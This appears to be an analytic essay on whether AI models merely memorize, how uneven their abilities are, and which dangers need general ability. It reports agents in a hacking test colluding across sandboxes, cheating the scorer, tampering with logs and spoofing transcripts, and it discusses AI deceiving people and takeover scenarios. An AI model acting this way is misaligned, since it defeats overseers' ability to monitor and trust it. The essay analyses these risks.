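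But it is one problem over a few months, and people haven't settled it either. Maynard's judgment of the August result and Claude's proposal for the chain of theta lifts are evidence against Zahavy's claim. If a new method counts as a new idea, the claim is probably already false. If a new idea means a new concept or question, the claim remains plausible, and ARC-AGI-4's planned test of the "invention gap" may help to decide whether it is true.

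The results so far provide little evidence about this stronger kind of novelty, partly because a computer can't check it. Lean can certify that a theorem is true but not that it was worth proving. Tao (2026) compares good open problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean. Anyone can produce unlimited problems, such as finding some very distant digit of pi, but almost none of them would teach mathematicians anything. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes subtracting everything AI can reproduce from a paper before giving its human author credit. The author would still get credit for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or reformulation, creating concepts and organizing a theory. Guo published this list in August, but three months later Claude's steps in the Riemann proof already looked like decisive observations, so at least one item on the list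 is no longer something only people can do.

### From mathematics to subjects without a checker

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, including research on AI itself. Williams raises the possibility that the necessary intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. These views are compatible, because people can't definitively test a wedding plan. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to Move 37, which surprised Go experts when the program AlphaGo played it in 2016. The comparison also supports Williams's doubt, because AlphaGo's originality never spread beyond Go, a game with an exact test of success.

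The value of a checker depends on how much each check costs. Suppose a model's proposals succeed at the October rate, about one in 11. If each test costs a dollar, finding a success costs about $11 on average. If each test is a laboratory experiment that costs $10,000, finding a success costs about $110,000. If there is no test, the user can't tell which of 11 proposals is the good one unless the model can identify it.

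The October release offers some evidence that models can do this, at least in mathematics. More than half of the results came without a complete Lean proof, so their correctness depended largely on the model's own judgment and on human readers. After four days, OpenAI had withdrawn only three of the 372. But four days is too short for experts to read hundreds of papers, and even an informal proof is far easier to check than a business strategy.

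Outside mathematics, the evidence for transfer is weaker. An earlier model seemed to do worse in *TasteVal* when it didn't receive a score after each experiment, and training on mathematics did not improve results on Minerva, even though its physics problems also have checkable answers. Neither result shows whether the models that solved the open problems also improved at work that can't be checked.

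So the proofs show that models can succeed on problems that aren't close to ones with known answers, which supports premise 2 for unfamiliar tasks that a computer can check. Success should carry over in part to tasks with slow or expensive tests, but at a higher cost. For work that depends on choosing good questions or on human judgment of the result, the proofs give little reason to expect the same progress, though they don't rule it out.

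## Uneven ability as evidence of memorization

Models that can assist with research on the Riemann hypothesis still miscount objects in photographs. Researchers call this a jagged profile, meaning that a model is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find no harder. Memorization would be a simple explanation, because a system that relies on stored examples will do well where its training data is dense and badly elsewhere. But weak vision or a poor memory would also make ability uneven, so unevenness is evidence of memorization only if the failures occur mostly where training data is sparse.

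### The jagged frontier

The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. When tasks were within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more of them, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. On work beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. The two kinds of work seemed about equally difficult, so the consultants had no easy way to tell when to trust the model.

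The experiment measured people working with a model, so it is only indirect evidence about the model's own abilities. It is also old, since the working paper came out two and a half years before the study appeared in a journal in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). Its lasting contribution is the idea that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model.

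### Jagged compared with what?

A model's abilities look uneven only relative to a baseline, usually what people find easy, and human abilities are uneven too. *FlowBench* (2026) tests understanding of where objects in a scene are after a movement. People got 87.2% of questions about relations right, such as which object is closer, but only 71.3% of questions about whether things are within a certain distance. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and 85.6%, so its lead was largest on the questions people got wrong most often. The comparison is approximate because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

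When the movement changed which object was in front, people scored 54%, and every wrong answer they gave had been correct before the movement. If a model made the same errors, a critic could easily take them as proof of recall.

In an interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell agreed with Yann LeCun that individual people are often not very general. She thinks human generality comes more from living in a society than from any one person's intelligence. If so, comparing a single model with "humans" may mean comparing it with the best of many specialists.

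Selection bias is also a problem, as it was with ARC-AGI, because people who build tests from tasks that are easy for people look for ones that models fail. An equally determined search for tasks that are easy for models and hard for people would make human ability look very uneven.

### What the rival explanations predict

In a 2025 statement reproduced in Willison (2025), the mathematician Daniel Litt listed long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles to AI doing research on its own. Only the lack of training data is close to the memorization reading. Weak perception is another possible explanation for uneven ability, and the main explanations make different predictions.

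| Explanation | Where models should fail |
|---|---|
| Memorization | Tasks with few similar examples in the training data |
| Unclear reward | Tasks whose results nobody can check cheaply and reliably |
| Weak perception | Tasks that depend on details of an image |
| Poor memory | Tasks that take a long time or require lasting learning |

These explanations overlap because an unclear reward also makes data scarce. If nobody can check the answers to a kind of problem, developers can't easily generate practice material for it. The most useful cases are therefore those where a model succeeds even though similar examples are scarce, or fails even though they are plentiful. The new proofs and the results on ARC-AGI-3's private games are successes with few similar examples, and memorization doesn't easily explain either.

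### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The team at Google wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. They then added three close variants of each question they used, making 136 families of four.

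The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Much of this drop is simple arithmetic. Getting a whole family right takes at least four correct answers, and a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will give four in a row with probability

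0.97^4 ≈ 89%

So the result shows that a small error rate matters a great deal when a task has to go right every time, not that the best models have large hidden gaps.

The weaker models give better evidence about the cause. In a comparison of 12 models, the least reliable succeeded consistently on only 18.6% of families, but every model gave at least one right answer in at least 98.5% of them. A model that could answer only by drawing on stored examples should have failed completely on any family for which it had no relevant example. Lucky guesses may explain part of this, since a question about mugs has a limited number of plausible answers, but the pattern looks more like an unreliable ability than a missing one.

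Inconsistent answers can support the deflationary reading. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions reworded without changing their meaning. The models often changed their answers, even with randomness in their output turned off. The memorization reading predicts this, because different words may fail to bring back a stored answer. But a model that assigns two answers nearly equal probability could also switch after a small change in wording.

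### Failures of sight

Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text questions. The perception explanation predicts this, because a model that has misread an image will be working from the wrong facts however long it reasons.

Other tests find the same weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures from 24 models and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring something the image didn't directly show, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. For 16% of the questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), none of the eight models initially tested gave a correct answer in any of three attempts. For counting questions, the figure was 61.8%. GPT-6 Astra, added later, came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested but did worse than Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving color.

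*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) shows the largest gap. Its tasks, which include counting the separate regions in a picture, require looking at many parts of an image. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved nine of 85 problems (10.6%) and Claude Fable 5 solved three. An unclear reward can't explain this gap, because the answers are exact. Neither can a lack of long-term memory, because counting regions doesn't require remembering anything for months.

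Scarce data is harder to rule out. The web has many photographs of mugs, but few captions mention which ones are steaming. Developers could test the two explanations by generating many counting puzzles and training a model on them. If the model could then also do new kinds of counting, the problem was probably a lack of training data. If it still confused the regions, its visual system was probably losing the necessary detail. However, models beat people at judging distances in *FlowBench*, so they don't see badly in every respect.

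### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

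All the explanations predict a low score in 2025, because freelance projects vary widely, can take a long time, often involve images and depend on a client's judgment. The index is therefore a poor test of why models fail, though it measures their usefulness well.

The rise shows that the early failures didn't mark a fixed limit, but it may exaggerate how much the underlying abilities improved, because one serious mistake can make a whole project fail. Suppose every project has ten parts, all of which have to be right, and mistakes are independent. An agent that scores 2.5% then gets each part right 69% of the time, and one that scores 41.3% gets each part right 92% of the time. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than the sixteenfold rise in the score.

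### Judging research proposals

Most of these projects combine several difficulties. Anthropic's benchmark comparing pairs of AI safety research proposals is a better test of the reward explanation, because it uses short texts and requires neither sight nor a long memory. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) explains that much safety research has no result that a computer can check, since it may concern the risks of systems that don't exist yet.

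Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements with a partner and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and that the researchers had felt confident about. The task was to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 got 60% right, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

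Guessing would get about 46 of the 92 pairs right, and Fable got about 55. The standard error of a guesser's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

Fable scored a little less than two standard errors above chance, and almost all the other models were also within two standard errors of chance. With so few pairs, the test can't distinguish a model with no judgment from one with a modest amount. Fable did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, scoring 69%. When both proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it.

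A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and Fable. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable wrote very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise both scores. Still, newer models have not done better so far. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reported that two scored near chance and one below it.

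This fits the reward explanation well. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near chance, although they were among the best models at tasks with clear tests of success. The memorization reading also fits, because the web contains many research papers but few careful comparisons of proposals nobody has carried out. The result is mainly evidence against the idea that models good at mathematics and programming automatically have good judgment about research.

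### Litt's case for lasting unevenness

Mathematics is useful for comparing the explanations because models' ability varies even within the subject. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Litt said models were better than he was at proving inequalities but poor at algebraic geometry, his own field. In algebraic geometry, they mostly looked for a published result close to the one they needed and added a step or two of reasoning. He guessed that inequalities were easier because developers could generate more data about them. A model can also explore an inequality by writing code, which doesn't help with many questions in geometry.

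This is some of the best evidence for the memorization reading, but the models probably lacked practice in using their knowledge of algebraic geometry, rather than text about the subject. Litt thought that a graduate student with the same knowledge would reason much better about the subject.

Litt had two further reasons to expect models to remain uneven. First, a mathematician gets to know a new object by playing with it for months, whereas a model can read a paper about the object but needs retraining to learn it in any lasting way. Second, research ability has many dimensions, and mathematicians differ so much that Litt doubted anyone else could prove exactly the theorems he was proving. On this view, a model can be an excellent mathematician and still be bad at problems that suit other people.

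Daniel Litt's forecasts turned out to be too cautious. He predicted that AI would solve none of the Millennium Prize problems on its own within ten years, but OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026, though the source of their plan is in dispute. He also named number theory, the field of the Riemann hypothesis, as a weak area. In March 2025 he bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, at three to one, that AI would not by itself produce papers worthy of a leading journal before 2030. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that by February 2026 he expected to lose. He conceded the bet that August.

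He was closer to right about the unevenness. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he said the models' best work still covered a fairly small part of mathematics. He had wrongly assumed that a model able to write one paper of that quality could write any of them. But he had also assumed that models would need the skills mathematicians use, and they had often made up for missing skills with superhuman strengths elsewhere. A weakness in one skill therefore doesn't always prevent a model from succeeding, because it may be able to do the task another way.

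### What a test measures

Mitchell makes a more basic objection, that researchers don't yet know how to measure AI's strengths and weaknesses. In the abstract of her article on six principles for evaluating AI, she argues that benchmark scores often predict real-world ability poorly. She recommends methods that psychologists use with babies and animals, who can't explain how they reached an answer either. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) describes one of her cautionary examples, Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. The horse was reacting to small movements of the person asking the question, and it failed when that person didn't know the answer.

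A question can also test different things in people and in models. Litt points out that a person solving a hard problem often has to work out that some intermediate result might exist, while a model may remember it. Epoch AI found a sign of this in its benchmark FrontierMath, whose problems are rated for required background, length of execution and creativity. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings for background or execution, but its scores did not correlate with the creativity ratings. People who did as well on the benchmark would probably be successful researchers, but the models of the time were not.

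So a high score may overstate a model's ability, but a low score can also understate it, as the scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness did. Mitchell's criticism is therefore a reason to vary the questions and test for simpler explanations before drawing a conclusion from either a success or a failure, and it doesn't favor the skeptics in particular.

### Whether the gaps close or only move

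Researchers can tell whether a gap has closed only if they keep the test the same while models change. One such test is SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions about everyday situations, including trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and its website used to state that they outperformed every model, the best of which had 81.9%. The site has since crossed out that claim. The rise on the Remote Labor Index also shows a gap shrinking on a fixed test, but the results on research proposals show no such progress.

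*Humanity's First Exam* can't yet settle the matter. Some model got the original question in each family wrong in May or June 2026, and by November the best models got nearly all the questions in the test right. But an original question qualified if the five models made even one mistake in 20 attempts between them, and no model had to get the variants wrong, so those earlier models might also have scored well.

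If models mainly memorize, developers will have to fill the gaps in their abilities one by one with new data, and progress on one kind of task will do little for the rest. If the cause is poor vision or memory, a single improvement could close many gaps at once. For example, retaining reasoning on ARC-AGI-3 greatly improved results across many different games without any data about them. Unclear rewards are probably the hardest cause to fix, because better vision or memory doesn't provide a reliable way to tell good judgment from bad.

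Jaggedness bears on premise 2, the claim that falling loss brings general ability, because it is a reason not to infer ability at one task from ability at another, though it gives no reason to expect the present weaknesses to last. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

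## Whether AI must be general to be dangerous

With abilities this uneven, a system could become dangerous at one task while still poor at most others. According to Premise 4, systems able to do great harm are dangerous, but the premise does not specify which abilities are needed, and these depend on the type of harm.

| Danger | What the AI has to do | Feedback on success | General ability needed |
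|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Find and use flaws in software | Immediate and exact | Little |
| Help with biological weapons | Advise a person who does the physical work | Slow, from a laboratory | Little for known weapons, more for new ones |
| Automated AI research | Write code, run experiments and eventually choose directions | Fast for benchmark scores, poor for judgment | Most of the skills of one profession |
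| Takeover by AI systems | Carry out long plans while people resist | Slow, and one failure may be final | A great deal |

The feedback column matters because models have improved fastest where a computer can check the result.

### Cyberattack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

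OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes to isolate them, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unapproved message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. The apparent motive was to learn how the scoring program worked. So the attack required skill with computers, but no goal beyond a test and little knowledge of other subjects.

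The attack may not have required exceptional skill. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report that security professionals mostly blame OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions and don't regard the attack as a new milestone in hacking. That makes the incident weaker evidence of what the best models can do, but it also means that agents can harm another company without being exceptional hackers if their developer is careless enough. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

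Hacking is also unusually tolerant of unreliable systems. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has only a 0.5% chance of finding a way into a network, and their attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.995^1200 ≈ 99.8%

The real chance would be lower, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. But an attacker needs only one success and, unlike people in most other kinds of work, usually knows at once which attempt worked.

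Defenders can run the same kind of search. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Word leaked early, and according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes came out, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. The defenders acted in time, but they might not have if an attacker had run the audit first.

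In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber abilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework, in one of its models, according to Bilge (2026) in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post for the campaign group ControlAI. Mathematical ability could add to the danger, because breaking an encryption scheme is largely a mathematical problem with an exact test of success. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that US security agencies and eight companies called in early December for a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption. The discoveries behind the agencies' warning are unpublished, so outsiders can't yet tell how much AI contributed to them.

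### Help with biological weapons

A person who wants to make a biological weapon can supply the hands, eyesight and common sense that a model lacks. The model only has to supply what the person is missing, which may be mostly knowledge. The best models already outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting.

These benchmarks don't measure manual skill or know-how that people acquire only by doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) addressed this gap with a randomized trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

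This was the largest public trial of its kind, and the researchers registered their analysis before they knew who had received which kind of help, so they couldn't pick a method to suit the results. But a trial of this size can miss a moderate benefit. For a task that about half of people complete, the difference between two groups of 76 would have to be roughly 16 percentage points to be statistically significant. The result also doesn't apply to newer models, or to trained biologists, who already have the manual skills.

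Anthropic has separate risk thresholds for AI help with existing and novel chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as reaching the threshold for existing weapons. In November the company judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the threshold for novel ones. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

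The deflationary readings are more reassuring about new weapons than about known ones. A system that only memorizes could still pass on dangerous knowledge from its training data. Lossy memory offers some protection, because an imperfectly recalled procedure may contain a plausible mistake that a novice wouldn't notice. Designing a new weapon would require more than recall, so that danger is further away if models can't go beyond their data.

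### Automated AI research

AI that speeds up AI research doesn't harm anyone directly, but the fear is that it will produce far more capable systems before anyone knows how to control them. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by analyzing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees between August and October 2026.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2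 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast.

The public evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark scores. On this index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

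The systems behind this acceleration still had large gaps in their abilities, which people were filling. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life".

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be speeding up AI researchers by much more than a factor of two. Suppose that computing power and better methods each used to supply half of all progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, these matter equally and output grows with the square root of labor, so tripling output takes nine times as much labor. Cotra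 roughly estimates that it takes ten times as much, to allow for ideas getting harder to find.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speedup. In an earlier survey of 130 employees, in March 2026, the median estimate was fourfold, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

The parts of the job that AI can't do limit how far this can go. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

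overall speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If AI makes 80% of the work go ten times as fast, the overall speedup is about 3.6. Doing that 80% instantly would raise the speedup only to 5. By this formula, a tenfold speedup requires AI to help with at least 90% of the work. That covers a wide range of research tasks, but not unrelated tasks such as driving a car.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, discusses a limit of this kind for programming. Anthropic reported that its developers were producing eight times as much code as before. If half of their time had gone to other work, and that work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most have doubled their output. So either AI is relieving the bottleneck too, or much of the extra code adds little. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

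METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would show how much the remaining gaps matter. Faster research also isn't a catastrophe in itself. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

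### Training inside a data center

Automated research matters to the argument about generality because a system that is good at research and little else might build one that is good at almost everything. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, considers this the main short-term danger. He worries that as AI development becomes automated, the quality and quantity of the labor behind it will increase rapidly (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

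One objection is that the resulting system would have practiced only on computers. Engineers use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the loss of performance when a system moves from simulated practice to reality. A data center has no police, rival companies or broken supply chains, so the system might be brilliant at mathematics and programming but helpless outside one. Christiano disagreed in a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), claiming that a system trained entirely inside a data center could still have abilities that would leave people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

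Christiano expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience. If he is right, training in simulation doesn't have to cover every situation, because the system can learn what it needs afterwards. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 give his view some support, but those games gave instant feedback. Feedback in the real world is more often vague, and models still can't learn video editing from vague comments.

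A system could also avoid some tasks that it does badly, for example by paying people to do physical work or deceiving them into doing it. Similarly, models have sometimes solved mathematical problems by relying on strengths that mathematicians lack. The system therefore wouldn't need every human skill, though it would still have to manage people well enough to get the work done.

Christiano's argument is about AI that is much better than people at almost everything, so it does not show that a narrow system could take over. He gives such AI about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if development doesn't slow down. He uses data centers to argue that training in a narrow setting doesn't guarantee narrow abilities. On the strict interpolation reading, it does, so the two views differ on premise 2 as much as on premise 4.

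### Ordinary defenses

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known defenders of a calmer view. Their April 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without anyone having to treat them as a separate species with its own plans. They recommend resilience as the general approach to catastrophic risks (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

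Narayanan and Kapoor applied this view to the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. They would identify particular risks and build defenses against each, whereas many people who work on AI safety assume that agents beyond human control could cause harm in endless ways. Narayanan and Kapoor consider cyberattacks urgent because agents can carry them out on their own, and they also want defenses against biological and military risks. They put more weight on control, which means restricting and monitoring what agents can do, than on giving agents better goals. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

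This approach suits the first two dangers in the table. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Early fixes limited the damage from the PHP flaws. A person who gets dangerous advice about biology still has to obtain materials and do the work, which gives the authorities other chances to intervene. These defenses work whether or not the AI understands anything. But someone has to put them in place in time, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

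They also concede that they gave too little weight to jaggedness, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. This matters because someone who expects all abilities to improve slowly together will also expect plenty of time to prepare for each danger. Uneven progress can bring one danger early even if the average ability of AI is unimpressive.

On the other hand, they think recent incidents support their view that danger grows gradually and with warning signs. The agents attracted wide attention while still far from causing serious harm, and they were bad at hiding their traces. That is true of the known attacks, but some agents were already trying to hide. Of the transcripts the METR investigators examined, 7% were spoofed, so monitoring that relies on an agent's own record may fail as agents improve.

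Takeover is the danger for which a lack of generality would matter most. The title of The Ezra Klein Show's interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), sums up the problem with inferring power from intelligence. A system that outthinks every scientist still needs computers, electricity, money and cooperation, all of which people control. To take them, it would have to deal with opponents who adapt to what it does, in conditions it could not fully rehearse.

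It would also have to be reliable. A hacking agent can fail a thousand times and try again, but a failed attempt to seize power might lead people to shut the system down. Suppose a takeover requires 50 critical steps, and the system gets each one right 97% of the time. Its chance of completing all of them is

0.97^50 ≈ 22%

Correcting mistakes would raise this figure, and determined opponents would lower it. Unreliability makes takeover less likely, but even a 22% chance of success would be intolerable for everyone else. The risk of failure would deter only a system that wanted to avoid being caught and could judge its chances.

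### Which dangers a deflationary reading would postpone

Even if one of the deflationary readings were true, it would hardly delay cyberattacks. Many new software flaws are instances of familiar mistakes, so a system that only recombined known techniques could still find them. Developers can also generate practice material with exact feedback, and the abilities the July attack required already exist.

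Help with known biological weapons wouldn't come much later either, since it depends largely on existing knowledge. The main obstacle in the trial seems to have been turning advice into laboratory work, and the deflationary readings don't address that. Help with new weapons would come later, unless combining known techniques is enough to design one.

The effect on automated AI research is harder to judge. Much of this research is trying variations on known methods and measuring the results, which a jagged system can do. METR's findings suggest that such systems have already sped up progress. But if further progress depends on an idea that recombination can't supply, such as a method of lasting learning, faster experiments might soon stop helping. Newport (2026) takes a similar view in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He thinks that superintelligence,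 if it is possible at all, is many key innovations away, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the idea that models will make those innovations themselves, but still thinks that pursuing superintelligence can do harm.

An AI takeover would be much further away, because a system limited to familiar situations would probably fail once people resisted it in unfamiliar ways. But the delay would last only as long as AI systems had this limit. The deflationary readings describe models that learn mainly from human text, and automated research could produce a different kind of system. To rule out an early takeover, a skeptic would therefore have to show both that today's models can't take over and that they can't help people find a better design.

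## How far the three readings should change estimates of timing

A skeptic who can't rule out an early takeover may still think it unlikely, so a forecaster has to estimate how probable the deflationary readings make it. If a reading is correct, some results are less likely than they would otherwise be. A forecaster should trust the reading less if those results occur and more if they don't. The size of the change depends on what the reading's defenders predicted beforehand.

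### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after a result = odds before × (chance of the result if the reading is true / chance if it is false)

Consider the strict form of Chollet's claim, that accuracy falls with distance from the training examples at any scale. The result is a score above 50% on the private ARC-AGI-3 games within six months of their release. The probabilities here are invented for illustration. Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds and thinks such a score has a 5% chance if the reading is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The odds become

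1 × (5% / 40%) = 1/8

and the probability of the reading falls from 50% to 1/9, or 11%. The answer is different if its defenders had hedged.

| What defenders expected | Chance of a high score if the reading is true | Probability of the reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 5% | 11% |
| Failure, unless the developer trained on similar games | 20% | 33% |
| Nothing in particular | 40% | 50% |

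People who expected models to fail can claim credit when they do. People who expected nothing in particular can't, though they also lose nothing when models succeed. Language models scored 5% or less on the first ARC-AGI puzzles from 2020 to 2024. If scores that low had a 90% chance on the strict reading and a 30% chance otherwise, they should have raised the odds of that reading from 1 to 3, and its probability from 50% to 75%. The other result multiplies the odds by 1/8, so the two together give odds of 3 × 1/8 = 3/8, which is a probability of 27%.

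The forecaster has to choose these percentages without being swayed by the result, which is hard when nobody outside a company knows what its models were trained on. A commenter on Patel's 2023 essay objected that it was impossible to evaluate a model without knowing its training set. The forecaster can also easily count the same evidence several times. Three successes that each divided the odds by eight would together divide them by 512 if they were independent. But the recent successes come from a few closely related models, and one improvement in reinforcement learning might explain several of them.

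### Predictions on the record

Patel complained that no skeptic had proposed the lookup-table account of GPT-4 in advance, and he was right to give little weight to an after-the-fact explanation. But skeptics had made other predictions, some of which his own essay cites. The psychologist Steven Pinker had listed limitations that he thought neural networks were bound to have in representing the rules of language, and Patel wrote that at first glance GPT-4 had none of them. Pinker had also described a lack of common sense in ChatGPT that, by Patel's account, GPT-4 fixed a month later. So Pinker had risked being wrong in the way Patel wanted skeptics to, and the results went against him. Litt took a similar risk when he bet on AI-written papers, and he also lost.

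Chollet did better. Language models failed his first ARC-AGI puzzles for five years, and before they succeeded on the third version, he said that any rapid improvement in scores on it would be real progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor. By that standard, the 62.7% that ARC Prize measured in September 2026 was real progress.

Believers in scaling have also made predictions that others could check. Gwern Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from 2022, contains speculation about the next two years, which a third party evaluated in October 2024. *2023 in AI predictions* is a collection of forecasts, and its compiler sets email reminders to check each one when its date arrives.

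### From a reading to a date

The probability that a reading is true doesn't settle when dangerous AI will arrive. A forecaster also needs to know how much difference the reading would make:

chance of early danger = P × (chance if the reading is true) + (1 − P) × (chance if it is false)

where P is the probability of the reading. Suppose the chance of dangerous AI before 2030 is 50% if the reading is false. The table uses the three values of P from the example above: 75% after the early failures alone, 27% after both results, and 11% after the later success alone. In the middle column, the reading nearly rules out early danger. In the last, automated research probably gets around the limit.

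| Probability of the reading | Chance of early danger if the reading makes it 10% | Chance of early danger if the reading makes it 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20% | 43% |
| 27% | 39% | 47% |
| 11% | 46% | 49% |

The middle column changes by 26 points from top to bottom, and the last column by only 6. Whether models only interpolate could therefore have little effect on a person's forecast. The forecast depends more on whether a system that only interpolates could help people build one without that limit.

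### What forecasters expect

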